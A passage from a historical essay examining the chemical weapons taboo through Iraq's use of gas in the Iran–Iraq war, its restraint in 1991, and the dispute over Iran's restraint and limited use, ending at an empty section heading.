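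Armies also neglect weapons that they never expect to use. In the BackStory interview, Price says that before the war, requests for money for gas failed in the United States because Roosevelt disapproved of it, and commanders then felt too poorly equipped to start a gas war. He says the Germans also thought they were behind. His 1995 article cites a postwar study by two German specialists as evidence that Germany gave gas a low priority partly because of international law.

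This explains the early part of the war better than the later part, because by 1944 both sides had plenty of gas. However, an army with large stocks can still lack commanders who have practised using them.

Price takes the argument further in *The World's Red Line*. Most weapons begin with serious faults, and armies improve them through use and learn to combine them with other tactics. He thinks the taboo interrupted this process for gas. If he is right, the taboo caused some of the poor military value that Devereaux measures, so that part cannot be an independent cause of restraint.

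This is plausible but hard to prove. Decades of Cold War research gave the superpowers much deadlier agents than those of 1918, but no convincing way to use them against each other. Price could reply that laboratory research cannot replace battlefield experience. But masks and protective suits also improved, and contaminated roads would still have hindered the attacker's own trucks, however much practice the attacker had.

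### Telling a norm from a rationalisation

A government that rejected gas for practical reasons may still claim to have acted on principle, so private papers, where officials have less reason to show off, are the natural place to look for its real motive. Overy, reviewing Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath*, a history of how the Allies dealt with the threat of gas, concludes that they may have cited the law but that other motives restrained them. He adds that Britain and the United States did hesitate because of world opinion, but might have used gas if they had thought it necessary. This suggests that the norm was a limited restraint that worked mainly through fear of others' disapproval.

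In 1945 General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, proposed using gas against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses psychological research into how people trade off values they normally refuse to compromise to argue that a taboo constrains people much less when it conflicts with another moral norm. A commander who thinks gas will save his own soldiers' lives may feel obliged to consider it. Marshall's proposal is therefore evidence against an absolute taboo, but it is compatible with one that would have stopped him from using gas merely for convenience.

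Governments eventually stopped arguing that gas was humane, which is good evidence that the norm against it had grown stronger. Germany defended gas in 1915 as no crueller than shellfire. During the 1926 debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that gas would be kinder than bayonets and shrapnel to what he called "the next savage race" that America fought. Iraq, by contrast, denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and when it admitted doing so, it pleaded self-defence and said that it supported the general rule. Iraq may have lied only because it feared punishment, not because it believed in the rule, but the lie was worth telling only if others believed in it.

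The most direct test of the taboo would be a large change in the military value of gas. Devereaux predicts that if someone invented an agent that could defeat masks and suits, chemical warfare would come "screaming back". If the taboo has force of its own, at least some states would refuse to use such an agent even at a real military disadvantage. No one has invented one. The nearest substitute is the case of Iraq in the early 1980s, when it badly needed something to stop Iran's infantry, and Iran had few masks and no gas with which to reply.

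## Iraq's adoption of gas in the war with Iran

Iraq did not expect to need gas when it invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Saddam Hussein thought he would win in five days, according to *Part II*, a Wilson Center article on what captured Iraqi records show about chemical warfare. Iran was in turmoil after its 1979 revolution, and its new rulers had purged the army. By the summer of 1988, almost eight years into the war, Iraqi field commanders could apparently order gas attacks without asking Baghdad.

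Iraq took its first steps towards adopting chemical weapons before the war, and well before it faced defeat. NTI, an American research group, dates its first attempts, which failed, to the 1960s, and the Wilson Center traces the later programme to the early 1970s. The war made the weapons far more attractive, and foreign help allowed Iraq to produce them in quantity.

### The failed invasion

Iraq sent seven of its twelve divisions into Iran. *Lessons Learned*, a study for the US Army War College (Pelletiere and Johnson 1991), describes them advancing about ten kilometres a day against very little opposition. They took one major city, Khorramshahr, but the casualties alarmed Saddam. He tried to keep casualties low for most of the war because Iraq had 16 million people to Iran's 45 million and he had been president only since 1979. About 85% of his soldiers were also Shia Muslims, whom Iran's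 leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, was urging to revolt.

In November 1981 Iran began attacking in human waves. At Bostan it sent hundreds of children ahead to set off the mines, followed by barely trained volunteers and then by the Revolutionary Guards. The Iraqi militia facing them fled. By June 1982 Iran had recovered nearly all its territory, and Saddam withdrew his forces to the border and offered a ceasefire. Khomeini refused because he now intended to overthrow Saddam.

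Iraq had gone from attacking Iran to fighting for its government's survival. Iran's main target was Basra, a largely Shia city close to the border, and Pelletiere and Johnson doubt that Iraq could have survived losing it. The Iraqis ringed Basra with earthworks, bunkers and dug-in tanks, and waited for the next attack. Saddam ran the defence from his palace and had political officers report on his commanders. Iraq's forces were by then a good example of what Devereaux calls a static-system army.

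Iraq had an obvious use for gas. It had better weapons than Iran but could not sustain equal losses, and Iranian troops were crossing open ground in crowds, mostly without gas masks. Iraq could use gas to break up the crowds without sending infantry to meet them.

Iraq started with tear gas, which it used several times in 1982. One Iranian attack failed because the gas surprised and confused the troops. There may have been earlier cases. In *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War*, Beuttel (1997), a former US Army intelligence officer, mentions a possible attack in late 1980 and the deaths of four Iranian soldiers in October 1982, probably from mustard agent.

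### Mustard agent and nerve agents

Most accounts date Iraq's regular use of lethal gas to 1983, though they disagree about the month. The CIA's intelligence assessment *Iran-Iraq* (November 1986) puts the first mustard attack in August 1983. In one of the earliest attacks, the Iraqis gassed Iranian troops on a mountain top, then counterattacked uphill and met their own gas coming down. They used gas more effectively in November 1983, when mustard agent caused several hundred Iranian casualties. The CIA considered it "instrumental" in stopping an Iranian attack.

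Foreign suppliers and advisers had made this possible. Egyptian scientists, whose country had used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, helped the Iraqis make rapid progress, and many of Iraq's specialists had studied at a military academy in Moscow. Until 1984, Iraq could freely buy what it needed abroad. A review by UN inspectors (United Nations 2006) found that the programme depended on these purchases because Iraq could not yet make the equipment or ingredients itself. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait helped pay for the war.

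Iraq lacked the civilian industry that, in Horowitz's theory, makes adoption cheap, so it bought equipment abroad. Western governments later restricted these sales, but the CIA judged in 1986 that their embargoes had probably only slowed the programme and made it more expensive. By then Iraq had most of the equipment it needed and was using front companies to get the rest.

Iraqi officials hardly hid their intentions. In a February 1984 press release, they warned the invaders that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide". That year Major General Maher Abdul Rashid told Western reporters he would gladly use a pesticide on "these swarms of insects" (quoted in Carus 1988, *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East*). This language resembles the contempt that Italian officials showed for Ethiopians, although Iraq and Iran were neighbours and had both joined the Geneva Protocol.

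The same February, thousands of Iranians crossed the marshes north of Basra in small boats. The Iraqis used mustard agent to cut the leading troops off from their supplies. When the Iraqis counterattacked, those troops had no ammunition and had not eaten for days. On 17 March 1984 Iraq used tabun, the first time any army had used a nerve agent in a conventional battle. Beuttel reports 400 Iranian gas casualties for that day but attributes only 40 to nerve agent.

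Gas was still a small part of Iraq's defence. When Iran crossed the marshes again in March 1985, Iraq made five gas attacks, which caused about 200 casualties and apparently no deaths. A mechanised division and the Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops, then destroyed the Iranian force from both sides.

### Al-Faw and the limits of gas

On the night of 10 February 1986, in a rainstorm, Iranian troops rafted across the Shatt al-Arab, the river on the border, and seized al-Faw at Iraq's southern tip. Iraq had left only a few militia units to guard the abandoned oil port. Pelletiere and Johnson think it had little strategic value in itself, but its loss brought Iranian missiles within range of Kuwait City and might have led Iraq's Gulf backers to look for a better protector. Saddam ordered his army to retake the port immediately, but the army tried for three weeks and failed.

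Iraq used more gas in these battles than ever before, but it affected the fighting less than in earlier years. The CIA estimated that Iran suffered about 8,000 gas casualties in February and March 1986, yet gas did not stop the Iranian advance or make the Iraqi counterattacks succeed.

One reason was that the Iranians had learned to expect gas. The disarmament researcher Zanders, in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, describes wide agreement that Iran began the war unprepared and gradually built up its defences. These gave some protection, though it was patchy. Beuttel says Iran bought protective gear from Britain, Germany and Czechoslovakia, but never enough, and trained its soldiers too little. Many men became casualties because their beards kept their masks from sealing.

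Poor Iraqi skill was the other main reason. The Iraqis sometimes used gas when the wind was blowing towards their own lines. Saddam had personally dictated air tactics that taught pilots to protect their aircraft above all, so they often bombed from too high to have much effect. Central control can make gas attractive to a distrustful ruler, but here it also made gas less effective.

The CIA concluded that Iraq would keep using gas but improve only marginally, and doubted that gas would be a major factor in the war's outcome. The agency may have underestimated how much the Iraqi army was about to change.

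### The response abroad

The CIA also observed that Iraq had suffered very little political damage from using gas. A UN team visited Iran in March 1984, examined patients and bombs, and found mustard agent and tabun. UN missions followed in 1986 and 1987, and three more in 1988, so governments had good evidence that Iraq was using gas.

The Security Council responded slowly and vaguely to Iraq's chemical attacks. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) recounts that the Council's statements of 1984 and 1985 deplored the attacks but urged both sides to obey the law. A resolution of February 1986 condemned chemical weapons but did not name Iraq as their user. The Council named Iraq the following month, but only in a declaration, which carries less legal weight than a resolution. None of its resolutions from 1986 to 1988 held Iraq responsible.

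Carus attributes this restraint to fear that Iraq would lose. Iran had held American diplomats hostage, attacked neutral shipping and promised to export its revolution, so many governments wanted Saddam to survive. The United States tried to cut off arms sales to Iran, and it gave Iraq maps and images of Iranian positions even though it knew Iraq was using gas. The Reagan administration opposed attempts by members of Congress to punish Iraq with sanctions.

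Iraqi leaders noticed that the international response was weak. In May 1988 an Egyptian newspaper asked Taha Yasin Ramadan, the first deputy prime minister, about foreign condemnation of the gas attacks. He replied, "I agree that the international community is weak."

The weak response explains why Iraq kept using gas better than why it started, because the first lethal attacks came before any investigation. Iraq did have an encouraging precedent, since nobody had punished Egypt for gassing Yemenis. Governments still objected to gas but objected more to an Iranian victory, so their weak response does not show that they had stopped caring about the chemical weapons taboo. Price's theory allows for a stronger interest to override a norm, but in this case the norm did little to protect Iranians from gas.

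### Attacks on civilians

Iraq increasingly attacked civilians as Iranian soldiers became better protected. In June 1987 its aircraft bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht with mustard agent and possibly nerve agents, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000, by Asadzade's figures. He calls this the first chemical attack aimed at a purely civilian population, but Italy had bombed Ethiopian villagers with mustard agent fifty years earlier. He counts 30 chemical attacks on population centres in the last phase of the war.

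Many of the victims were Iraq's own citizens. The Wilson Center's *Part I* lists Kurdish rebels and civilians in northern Iraq among the targets, as well as villages on the Iranian side of the border. Some Kurdish groups had been fighting the Iraqi government with Iranian help, and Saddam's forces attacked both the rebels and their communities.

The worst attack came in March 1988 at Halabja, a mostly Kurdish town of about 20,000 people near the Iranian border. Iranian forces were attacking the area, and the Iraqi government had ordered the residents to leave, but many stayed. Iraqi planes then dropped chemical bombs on the town. A Los Angeles Times report from Baghdad that August, *Iraqis’ Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation*, described people dying in the basements where they had sheltered. The usual estimate is up to 5,000 dead, and Beuttel also gives a figure of 7,000 injured.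 Some American officials blamed Iran for many of the deaths, but according to The Trench, they based this on little more than conjecture.

If those figures are roughly right, about 40% of the casualties at Halabja died, a far higher share than among soldiers in this war or the First World War. The residents had no masks, no training and no aircraft to defend them. The attack had some military purpose, since Iranian troops were nearby, but observers at the time found no Iranian casualties there, and some concluded that Iraq meant it mainly as a lesson to the Kurds.

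The attack also frightened Iran. The Revolutionary Guards filmed the dead and showed the film to recruits to make them hate Saddam. According to Beuttel, the film demoralised the recruits and gave them an exaggerated idea of what gas could do, and Iranian soldiers later panicked under gas attack at al-Faw and Majnoon.

### The offensives of 1988

The Iraqi army that fought in 1988 was much better than the one that had lost al-Faw. In July 1986 its generals had persuaded Saddam to call up far more men, including university students, and to let commanders direct long battles themselves. They put many of the recruits into new Republican Guard brigades.

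Iran made its greatest attempt to take Basra in January 1987 and failed. Pelletiere and Johnson consider this the decisive battle of the war. Some estimates put Iranian casualties in the wider campaign as high as 70,000. Pelletiere and Johnson suspect the true number was lower, and estimate Iraqi casualties at about 10,000. The next winter Iran could not raise enough volunteers for another big offensive. Its leaders had concluded that beating Iraq would take more than five years of retraining.

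Iraq then attacked. Its troops had secretly rehearsed on huge mock-ups of their targets in the desert, and in some places they outnumbered the Iranians by as much as 50 to 1. They recaptured al-Faw in about 36 hours in April, Shalamcheh in eight hours in May, and the Majnoon Islands in four hours in June.

Iraq's plans for these three attacks included gas. Military sources told the Los Angeles Times that Iraq had used it liberally in all three and in a fourth attack at Zubaidat. Defence experts believed that the supreme command had given field commanders the authority to use it. Before 1988 Iraq had used gas mainly to stop Iranian attacks and support counterattacks, but now it was using gas in offensives it had planned for months. It reportedly used tear gas as well, which spread alarm because Iranian soldiers could not tell it from lethal gas.

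These offensives do not fit easily with the idea that gas loses its value as an army improves, because Iraq apparently got its best results from gas when its army was at its best. Horowitz's emphasis on organisation helps explain this, since an army that could coordinate tanks, guns and infantry could also fit gas into its plans. But Iraq was still not using the modern system in Biddle's sense. Its attacks followed a script, and the Iranian defenders were few, tired and dug into known positions. Iraq's skill may have made gas more effective at a time when the army needed it less because of its superior numbers.

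### Counting the Iranian casualties

Beuttel lists 195 Iraqi chemical attacks on Iranian forces and puts Iranian gas casualties at 25,600 by April 1988. He thinks the heavy use of gas in the last months of the war may have raised the total to 45,000. If both numbers are right, more than two-fifths of the casualties came in the final four months. But Carus, writing in December 1988, gives 45,000 as an Iranian estimate that covers both Iranians and Kurds, including civilians. Beuttel may therefore be counting some civilians as soldiers.

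The number of deaths is even less certain.

| Count | Gas casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian figures in Carus, dated April 1987 | 27,571 | 262 | 1% |
| Beuttel, to April 1988 | 25,600 | 260, or perhaps 2,600 | 1% or 10% |
| Patients at one Tehran hospital, early 1986 | 400 | 11 | 3% |
| Iranian claim for Majnoon, June 1988 | 4,060 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Beuttel, whole war | 45,000 | about 2,500 | 6% |

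Beuttel suspects that the 260 deaths in his source should be 2,600. Carus gives a similar figure, 262, which suggests that Iran reported the lower number at the time. Carus's date is harder to accept, because he reports more casualties by April 1987 than Beuttel does for a year later. Both may have used the same Iranian count, with one of them giving the wrong year.

The low number of deaths does not fit Iran's other claims. By March 1984 Iran had alleged 1,200 deaths from gas. In 1996 the head of an Iranian foundation for victims reportedly said that gas had killed 25,000 soldiers. Beuttel points out that this would be 56% of all gas casualties, and he thinks someone added a zero to 2,500. His explanation is plausible but a guess, and another source he cites gives 5,000 deaths.

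Pelletiere and Johnson estimated that 2–3% of Iranian gas casualties died, and found it remarkable that nerve agents had not raised the share. About the same share of American gas casualties died in the First World War. Gas probably caused about 4% of all Iranian combat casualties, which is also close to its share on the Western Front.

Wartime counts miss much of the harm. Up to 100,000 Iranians were exposed to gas, and about 30,000 of them were still receiving treatment more than three decades later. Beuttel describes a man gassed at sixteen who seemed to recover, but whose lungs failed eight years later. A count made in 1988 would not include anyone who died that way.

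### How much gas affected the outcome

Many observers in 1988 thought gas had helped Iraq win. On 28 April, days after Iraq recaptured al-Faw, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning wrote in a memorandum to the director of the CIA that there was growing evidence gas had "contributed significantly" to the victory (Allen 1988, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare*). That August a military analyst in Baghdad told the Los Angeles Times that gas had been important in Iraq's victories on land. A Western diplomat thought it had also helped persuade Iran to accept the ceasefire.

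A 2013 *Foreign Policy* report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted, goes further and attributes the success of the offensives largely to nerve agents. Asadzade calls gas "arguably decisive".

American military writers were more doubtful. A US Navy document on GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department archive, concludes that gas probably caused fewer casualties than the same weight of explosives would have. But according to the document, gas also had the important effects of stopping Iran from massing troops for a long-promised "final offensive" and often ruining Iranian morale.

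Another study on GulfLINK examines a report that Iraq had gassed the Iranian headquarters at al-Faw in 1988. The headquarters fell within 38 minutes of the start of the attack. The study describes gas as an unlikely reason for this and suggests a powerful type of explosive instead. Much of the text matches Pelletiere and Johnson's, so the two should not count as independent opinions. Pelletiere and Johnson also doubted that Iraq had used sarin at al-Faw or in the later offensives.

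Later evidence has undermined the doubt about sarin. Iraq told UN inspectors that it had used 600 tons of it during the war, along with 1,800 tons of mustard agent and 140 tons of tabun. An Iraqi general, Ra'ad al-Hamdani, admitted in an interview after 2003 that gas used at al-Faw in 1988 had blown back over Iraqi lines. The study may still be right about the headquarters, and the doubts it raised about that building did not rule out Iraqi use of gas elsewhere on the peninsula.

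Pelletiere and Johnson's more important argument is that Iran's army was already collapsing. With its volunteers gone and the Iraqis attacking in overwhelming numbers, Iran would probably have lost al-Faw and Majnoon even if Iraq had not used gas. Gas may well have made the victories faster and saved Iraqi lives, which mattered a great deal to Saddam.

The case that gas affected Iran's decision to stop fighting is stronger. In the letter explaining why he accepted the ceasefire, Khomeini cited "the enemy's extensive use of chemical weapons and our inability to neutralize them". Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who commanded Iran's forces at the time and helped persuade him, later said that Halabja had frightened even the leaders of the Revolutionary Guards. He feared that Iraq could do the same to Tabriz, a major Iranian city, and that Iran would be unable to respond.

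This fear was reasonable. From February 1988 Iraq fired 164 missiles at Tehran and other cities, and people in Tehran worried that the next ones would carry gas. In his April memorandum, Allen judged the chance of chemical attacks on cities to be small but growing. According to Asadzade, Saddam also sent word through Arab governments that unless the Iranians made peace, he would use weapons they had never considered.

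But Khomeini had promised to fight until Saddam fell, and blaming an outlawed weapon was easier than blaming his own strategy. His letter also said that his commanders saw no prospect of a quick victory. Iraqi air raids had badly damaged the economy, Iranians were tired of the war, and the American navy was increasing its strength in the Gulf. Saddam had his own reasons to praise gas. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for his weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that he believed gas had stopped Iran's ground offensives, although it had failed to stop the one at al-Faw in 1986.

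Gas probably helped end the war sooner, at least as much by causing fear as by disabling soldiers. There is not enough evidence to say that without gas Iraq would have lost or Iran would have kept fighting for much longer. Iraq's declared total for the whole war, about 2,500 tons, was also modest by earlier standards, at around 4% of what armies used in 1918 alone.

### Why Iraq did not use gas in 1991

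Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove his army out early the next year. He was losing badly and still had chemical weapons and officers who knew how to use them, yet he did not use gas against the coalition. A change in his moral outlook is an unlikely explanation, since the war with Iran had ended less than three years earlier, but he now faced a very different enemy.

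The coalition could retaliate far more heavily than Iran could. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons. Many people have read this as a nuclear threat, though the letter did not mention nuclear weapons. The letter also gave this warning about destroying Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops still set fire to hundreds of oil wells, so the threat did not deter everything it covered. But Saddam could reasonably have expected a much harsher response to gassing American soldiers than to burning oil.

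Iraq also fired missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads. Israel had nuclear weapons, and Carus considered it the only country in the region with a comprehensive programme to protect civilians from gas. Either fact could have deterred Saddam from using gas, so the attacks do not show whether he feared retaliation or expected gas to achieve little.

The speed of the campaign is another possible explanation. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then won the ground war in about 100 hours. In a study finished just before the ground war, Pelletiere and Johnson noted that Iraqi commanders reacted badly to rapid change and had never faced an effective air force. They also expected that destroying Iraq's artillery would remove most of the chemical threat. Iraq had used gas most successfully when it had time to prepare, and the coalition gave it none once the ground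 attack began.

The speed of the coalition's ground offensive explains less about why Iraq did not use gas in the weeks before it. Coalition troops were gathered in Saudi Arabia for months, and at the end of January Iraqi forces crossed the border and briefly held the Saudi town of Khafji. They chose the time and place of that attack but still did not use gas.

Iraq would probably have gained little by using gas against the coalition. Coalition soldiers had masks, suits and training, and in the cool Gulf winter they could wear the gear without the heat exhaustion that Meselson describes. The poorly protected Iranians had often panicked under gas, but troops who trusted their equipment were less likely to. Gas might have slowed the coalition somewhat, at the risk of provoking a much larger war. Its low military value and the fear of retaliation both gave Saddam reason not to use it, and the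 available evidence does not show which mattered more to him.

Saddam may also have been saving gas for a worse emergency. Pelletiere and Johnson predicted that Iraq might not use gas against American forces unless it became desperate. The coalition set out to free Kuwait and stopped without marching on Baghdad. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam believed that his unconventional weapons had deterred the coalition from going further. He was probably wrong, since the coalition had political reasons to stop. But if he already saw the weapons as a deterrent during the war, he had good reason to keep his gas in reserve as long as his government was safe.

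## Iran's restraint and the dispute over it

Iran had stronger grounds than most countries for using gas. Iraq had used it first, the Security Council would not hold Iraq responsible, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards wanted to retaliate with gas. Yet the captured Iraqi files described in the Wilson Center's *Part III* list only eight Iranian attacks with mustard agent, phosgene or an unidentified gas, all in 1987 and 1988. Beuttel counted 195 Iraqi attacks on Iranian forces. Iranian officials say their country held back on religious principle and never put its gas into weapons. Sceptics think Iran had too little gas to matter, or feared how Iraq would respond.

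### What Iran built

The US Defense Intelligence Agency dates the start of Iran's programme to 1983 and says the Revolutionary Guards ran it at first, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*. Iraqi intelligence gave the same year. Zanders, on The Trench, doubts that any weapons programme had got very far by late 1983 or early 1984, because Iran was still scrambling for protective gear then.

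In 1984, Iranian officials nevertheless began threatening to use gas. Zanders collected many of their statements, as did Eisenstadt in *What Iran's Chemical Past Tells Us About Its Nuclear Future* (2014).

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Rafsanjani, speaker of parliament | Iran could easily fill its artillery shells with poison |
| April 1984 | Said Rajaie Khorassani, ambassador to the UN | Iran can make chemical weapons and may use them if Iraq repeats its crime |
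| March 1985 | Ali Khamenei, president | Iran will give "a firmer reply" if Iraq uses gas |
| August 1986 | Rafsanjani | Iran can now retaliate at Iraq's level |
| December 1987 | Mir Hossein Mousavi, prime minister | Iran is producing chemical weapons (he took this back within days) |
| March 1988 | Kamal Kharrazi, head of war information | Iran has not decided to use gas but may have to |

The early threats were mostly bluff. Zanders thinks Iran almost certainly could not make gas in 1984. In December 1986, Iraqi intelligence judged that Iran had no effective chemical weapons of its own and could make only small amounts of mustard agent. If that was right, Rafsanjani's boast that year was also false. The claim Mousavi withdrew was probably closest to the truth.

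Iran joined the CWC in 1997 and had publicly acknowledged its wartime programme by the following year. Its formal declaration is confidential, but the Wilson Center reports that Iran told the United States in 2004 that it had made 20 tonnes of sulfur mustard and four tonnes of nitrogen mustard, a related agent, in 1987 and 1988, stored them in barrels and destroyed them between 1990 and 1992. The total is about 1% of the gas Iraq used in the war, or a little over two weeks' supply at Iraq's average rate of use.

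Iran also said it had never put these agents into weapons, which is probably untrue. In 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs with Persian markings, all containing mustard agent. American officials told reporters they were fairly sure Iran had made the shells for Libya. Newspapers had reported in 1987 that Iran was trading chemical weapons to Libya for sea mines or missiles, and Iraqi intelligence had heard the same from Egypt. The Wilson Center adds that the bombs are unlikely to have been captured Iraqi stock, because Iranian troops never overran an Iraqi airfield. In 2018, in remarks reproduced by The Iran Primer, an American ambassador complained that Iran had never declared the transfer, even after a formal OPCW request. Iranian officials dismissed the American claims.

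The United States also accuses Iran of a newer programme. Shampaine (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine* that Iran was developing weapons from medical drugs that act on the nervous system, citing leaked Iranian documents. FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) gathers American and Israeli accusations to press for action. Iran says it has always complied with the CWC. Whether or not the accusations are true, they are poor evidence of what Khomeini believed in the 1980s.

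### Khomeini's objection

The main witness for the religious explanation is Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister of the Revolutionary Guards. Porter (2014), in *When the Ayatollah Said No to Nukes*, reports an interview in which he described two meetings with Khomeini. At one, in 1984, Rafighdoost presented a list of new weapons teams, including one for chemical, biological and nuclear work. Khomeini told him that Islam forbade such weapons and that he should make masks and antidotes instead.

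After Iraq bombed the town of Sardasht in June 1987, Rafighdoost and the defence ministry began making mustard agent without telling Khomeini. Rafighdoost then asked about using it to retaliate. Khomeini refused again and asked, "If we produce chemical weapons, what is the difference between me and Saddam?"

Porter treats these refusals as a fatwa, a ruling on Islamic law, that bound the whole government because Khomeini led it. But there is no text of the fatwa, because Khomeini never wrote one, according to Rafighdoost. Rafighdoost gave this account in 2014, when Iran wanted foreign negotiators to believe that a similar fatwa ruled out nuclear weapons. Simonen (2017), in *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law*, takes the religious explanation seriously but objects that all of Porter's sources favoured the government.

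Some evidence from the time supports the story. When Mousavi withdrew his claim in December 1987, he said that Iran would make chemical weapons "only when Islam allows us". A British newspaper mentioned a fatwa within days. So Rafighdoost did not invent the religious objection for the nuclear talks.

Porter's account of how the programme ended is harder to accept. He dates the second meeting to about December 1987 and says Khomeini's answer ended the programme. But Iran told the United States that it had also made mustard agent in 1988. In 1998 its ambassador, Mohammad Reza Alborzi, told the members of the CWC that after the ceasefire Iran had reversed its decision to develop chemical weapons.

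A biography of Khomeini by the journalist Baqer Moin, which Eisenstadt cites, gives a different reason for the refusal. As the war effort collapsed in May and June 1988, the Revolutionary Guards proposed using gas. Rafsanjani convinced Khomeini that this would bring more missile attacks on Tehran, possibly with chemical warheads. If Moin is right, the Guards did not think an earlier fatwa had settled the question, and Khomeini refused because he feared retaliation.

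Khomeini's objection could have been sincere without being absolute. A 1985 book from the Iranian army's ideological department taught that Muslims must not use chemical weapons but could make them for deterrence, and that using them became a duty if the enemy used them. Khomeini himself had allowed retaliation for Iraqi air raids on cities, provided Iran first warned residents by radio. In 1988 he wrote that the government could suspend even the pilgrimage to Mecca if the country's interests required it.

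Simonen concludes that religious norms restrained Iran, but less so as the war continued and other countries did nothing. Eisenstadt infers from Iran's raids on Iraqi cities that it would have used gas if it had been able to deliver it, unless there were practical or political reasons not to. The comparison between the raids and gas is imperfect, because Islamic law has a specific rule against poison and a radio warning at least gives people time to leave. But the raids do show that Khomeini was willing to bend a moral rule under pressure.

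### Too little gas, too late

Until 1987 Iran had hardly any gas of its own, so religion isn't needed to explain its restraint in those years. By the time it sought supplies abroad, Western governments had tightened the export rules that had let Iraq buy freely. Iran used front companies and looked for help in India, Syria and West Germany. In 1987 and 1988, Iraqi intelligence still thought Iran was limited by a shortage of raw materials or empty shells. It also noted that the Iranians could not keep much chemical ammunition near their guns, for fear that Iraqi aircraft or artillery would hit it.

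Zanders points out on The Trench that even once Iran had chemical agents, it would have needed trained gunners, secure supplies and rules about who could order their use. Iraq took more than four years after its first large attacks to integrate gas properly into its offensives. Iran began making mustard agent in September 1987, eleven months before the ceasefire, according to the document it supplied in 2004.

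Michael Brill, who wrote the Wilson Center articles, rejects the argument that Iran lacked the time. He points out that mustard agent is First World War technology and that other governments in the region had known how to make it for decades. This is a good argument that Iran could have had chemical weapons, but it doesn't show that Iran could have used them on anything like Iraq's scale.

By 1988 Iran had some gas, but it was losing the war and Iraqi missiles were hitting Tehran. Estimates of how many people fled the city that spring range from a quarter to half of its population. Zanders thinks Iran had no hope of coming out ahead in an escalating chemical war, whatever it produced. In a 1999 article, Alborzi and Mohammad Javad Zarif, later foreign minister, wrote that religious leaders found it very hard to condone using gas even in reprisal, but also that Iran's primitive capability was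 no match for Iraq's. This practical explanation deserves some weight because it is less flattering to Iran and comes from officials who defend the religious one.

### The value of being the victim

Iran first complained to the UN about Iraq's use of gas in November 1983 and repeatedly asked for investigators. Retaliating with gas would have weakened that complaint, even if retaliation was legal. Iran had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 without reserving the right to retaliate, so Simonen thinks any use would have violated the Protocol. Eisenstadt says Iran shared the common view that the Protocol allowed retaliation in kind.

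The campaign brought Iran very little. After Halabja, the Security Council condemned chemical warfare without blaming anyone, in a meeting that Zanders says lasted barely five minutes. But from late 1987 the United States was pressing the Council for an arms embargo because Iran refused a ceasefire, and an Iranian gas attack would have made an embargo easier to get. This may be one reason Mousavi took back his claim about production.

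Brill objects in the Wilson Center articles that Iran gave up nothing by condemning a weapon it didn't have. That is fair for the years before 1987, and it makes the diplomatic motive nearly impossible to test for that period. Afterwards Iran had more of a real choice. Iran still draws on its history as a victim in diplomacy. In a 2025 dispute over Iran's seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, the *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called the country "the biggest victim of chemical weapons in contemporary history".

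### Did Iran use gas?

The best evidence that Iran used chemical weapons comes from files that American forces captured in Iraq in 2003. In *We attacked them with chemical weapons, and they attacked us*, Brill set out to compare these files with UN reports and interviews with Iraqi generals. He found fourteen relevant files, totaling nearly 300 pages. According to the Wilson Center, Iraqi military intelligence recorded six Iranian attacks with mustard agent, one with phosgene and one with an unknown gas between April 1987 and May 1988. It also recorded several tear gas attacks, the first in 1983.

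These were secret reports, written to warn Iraqi troops, and they contradict Iraq's propaganda. Saddam told visiting American senators in 1990 that Iran had used chemical weapons first, in the battle for Khorramshahr early in the war. His intelligence service had recorded no such use. Officers inventing evidence to please him would probably have supported his story.

But they could still have been mistaken. Iraq gassed its own men several times, and a soldier with mustard burns may not know whose shell caused them. In 1987, UN investigators examined injured soldiers in Iraq but could not tell who was responsible. They found no mustard agent in the shells Iraq said it had captured from Iran. In 1988 Iraq showed them 141 mortar rounds, and tests were again inconclusive. An Iraqi laboratory did find mustard agent in a captured shell, and the agent's composition differed from that of Iraq's own.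 This would be strong evidence, but nobody outside Iraq confirmed it.

The dates also conflict. According to the Iraqi files, Iran used mustard agent in April 1987, five months before Iran says it began making any. Iran may have started earlier than it admits, or fired captured Iraqi shells, or the Iraqis may have blamed Iran for their own gas. Iraq's December 1986 assessment that Iran had small amounts of mustard agent slightly favours an earlier start.

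American claims from the time are much weaker. A paper placed in the Congressional Record in September 1988 said that Iran had been using tabun since 1984. Zanders suspects that the paper relied partly on Iranian opposition groups, whose reports other exiles considered unreliable. Iraqi intelligence recorded no nerve agent attacks, though it had every reason to notice them.

Zanders first examined the allegations in 2001, before these files were available, and concluded that Iran had used gas sporadically at most. The files have not changed his mind. The Wilson Center quotes him as saying that "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity". He and Brill disagree less than it seems, since Brill also describes Iranian use as very limited. Iran probably did use mustard agent a handful of times, with little effect on the war, but no independent investigator has confirmed any case.

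### The accusation over Halabja

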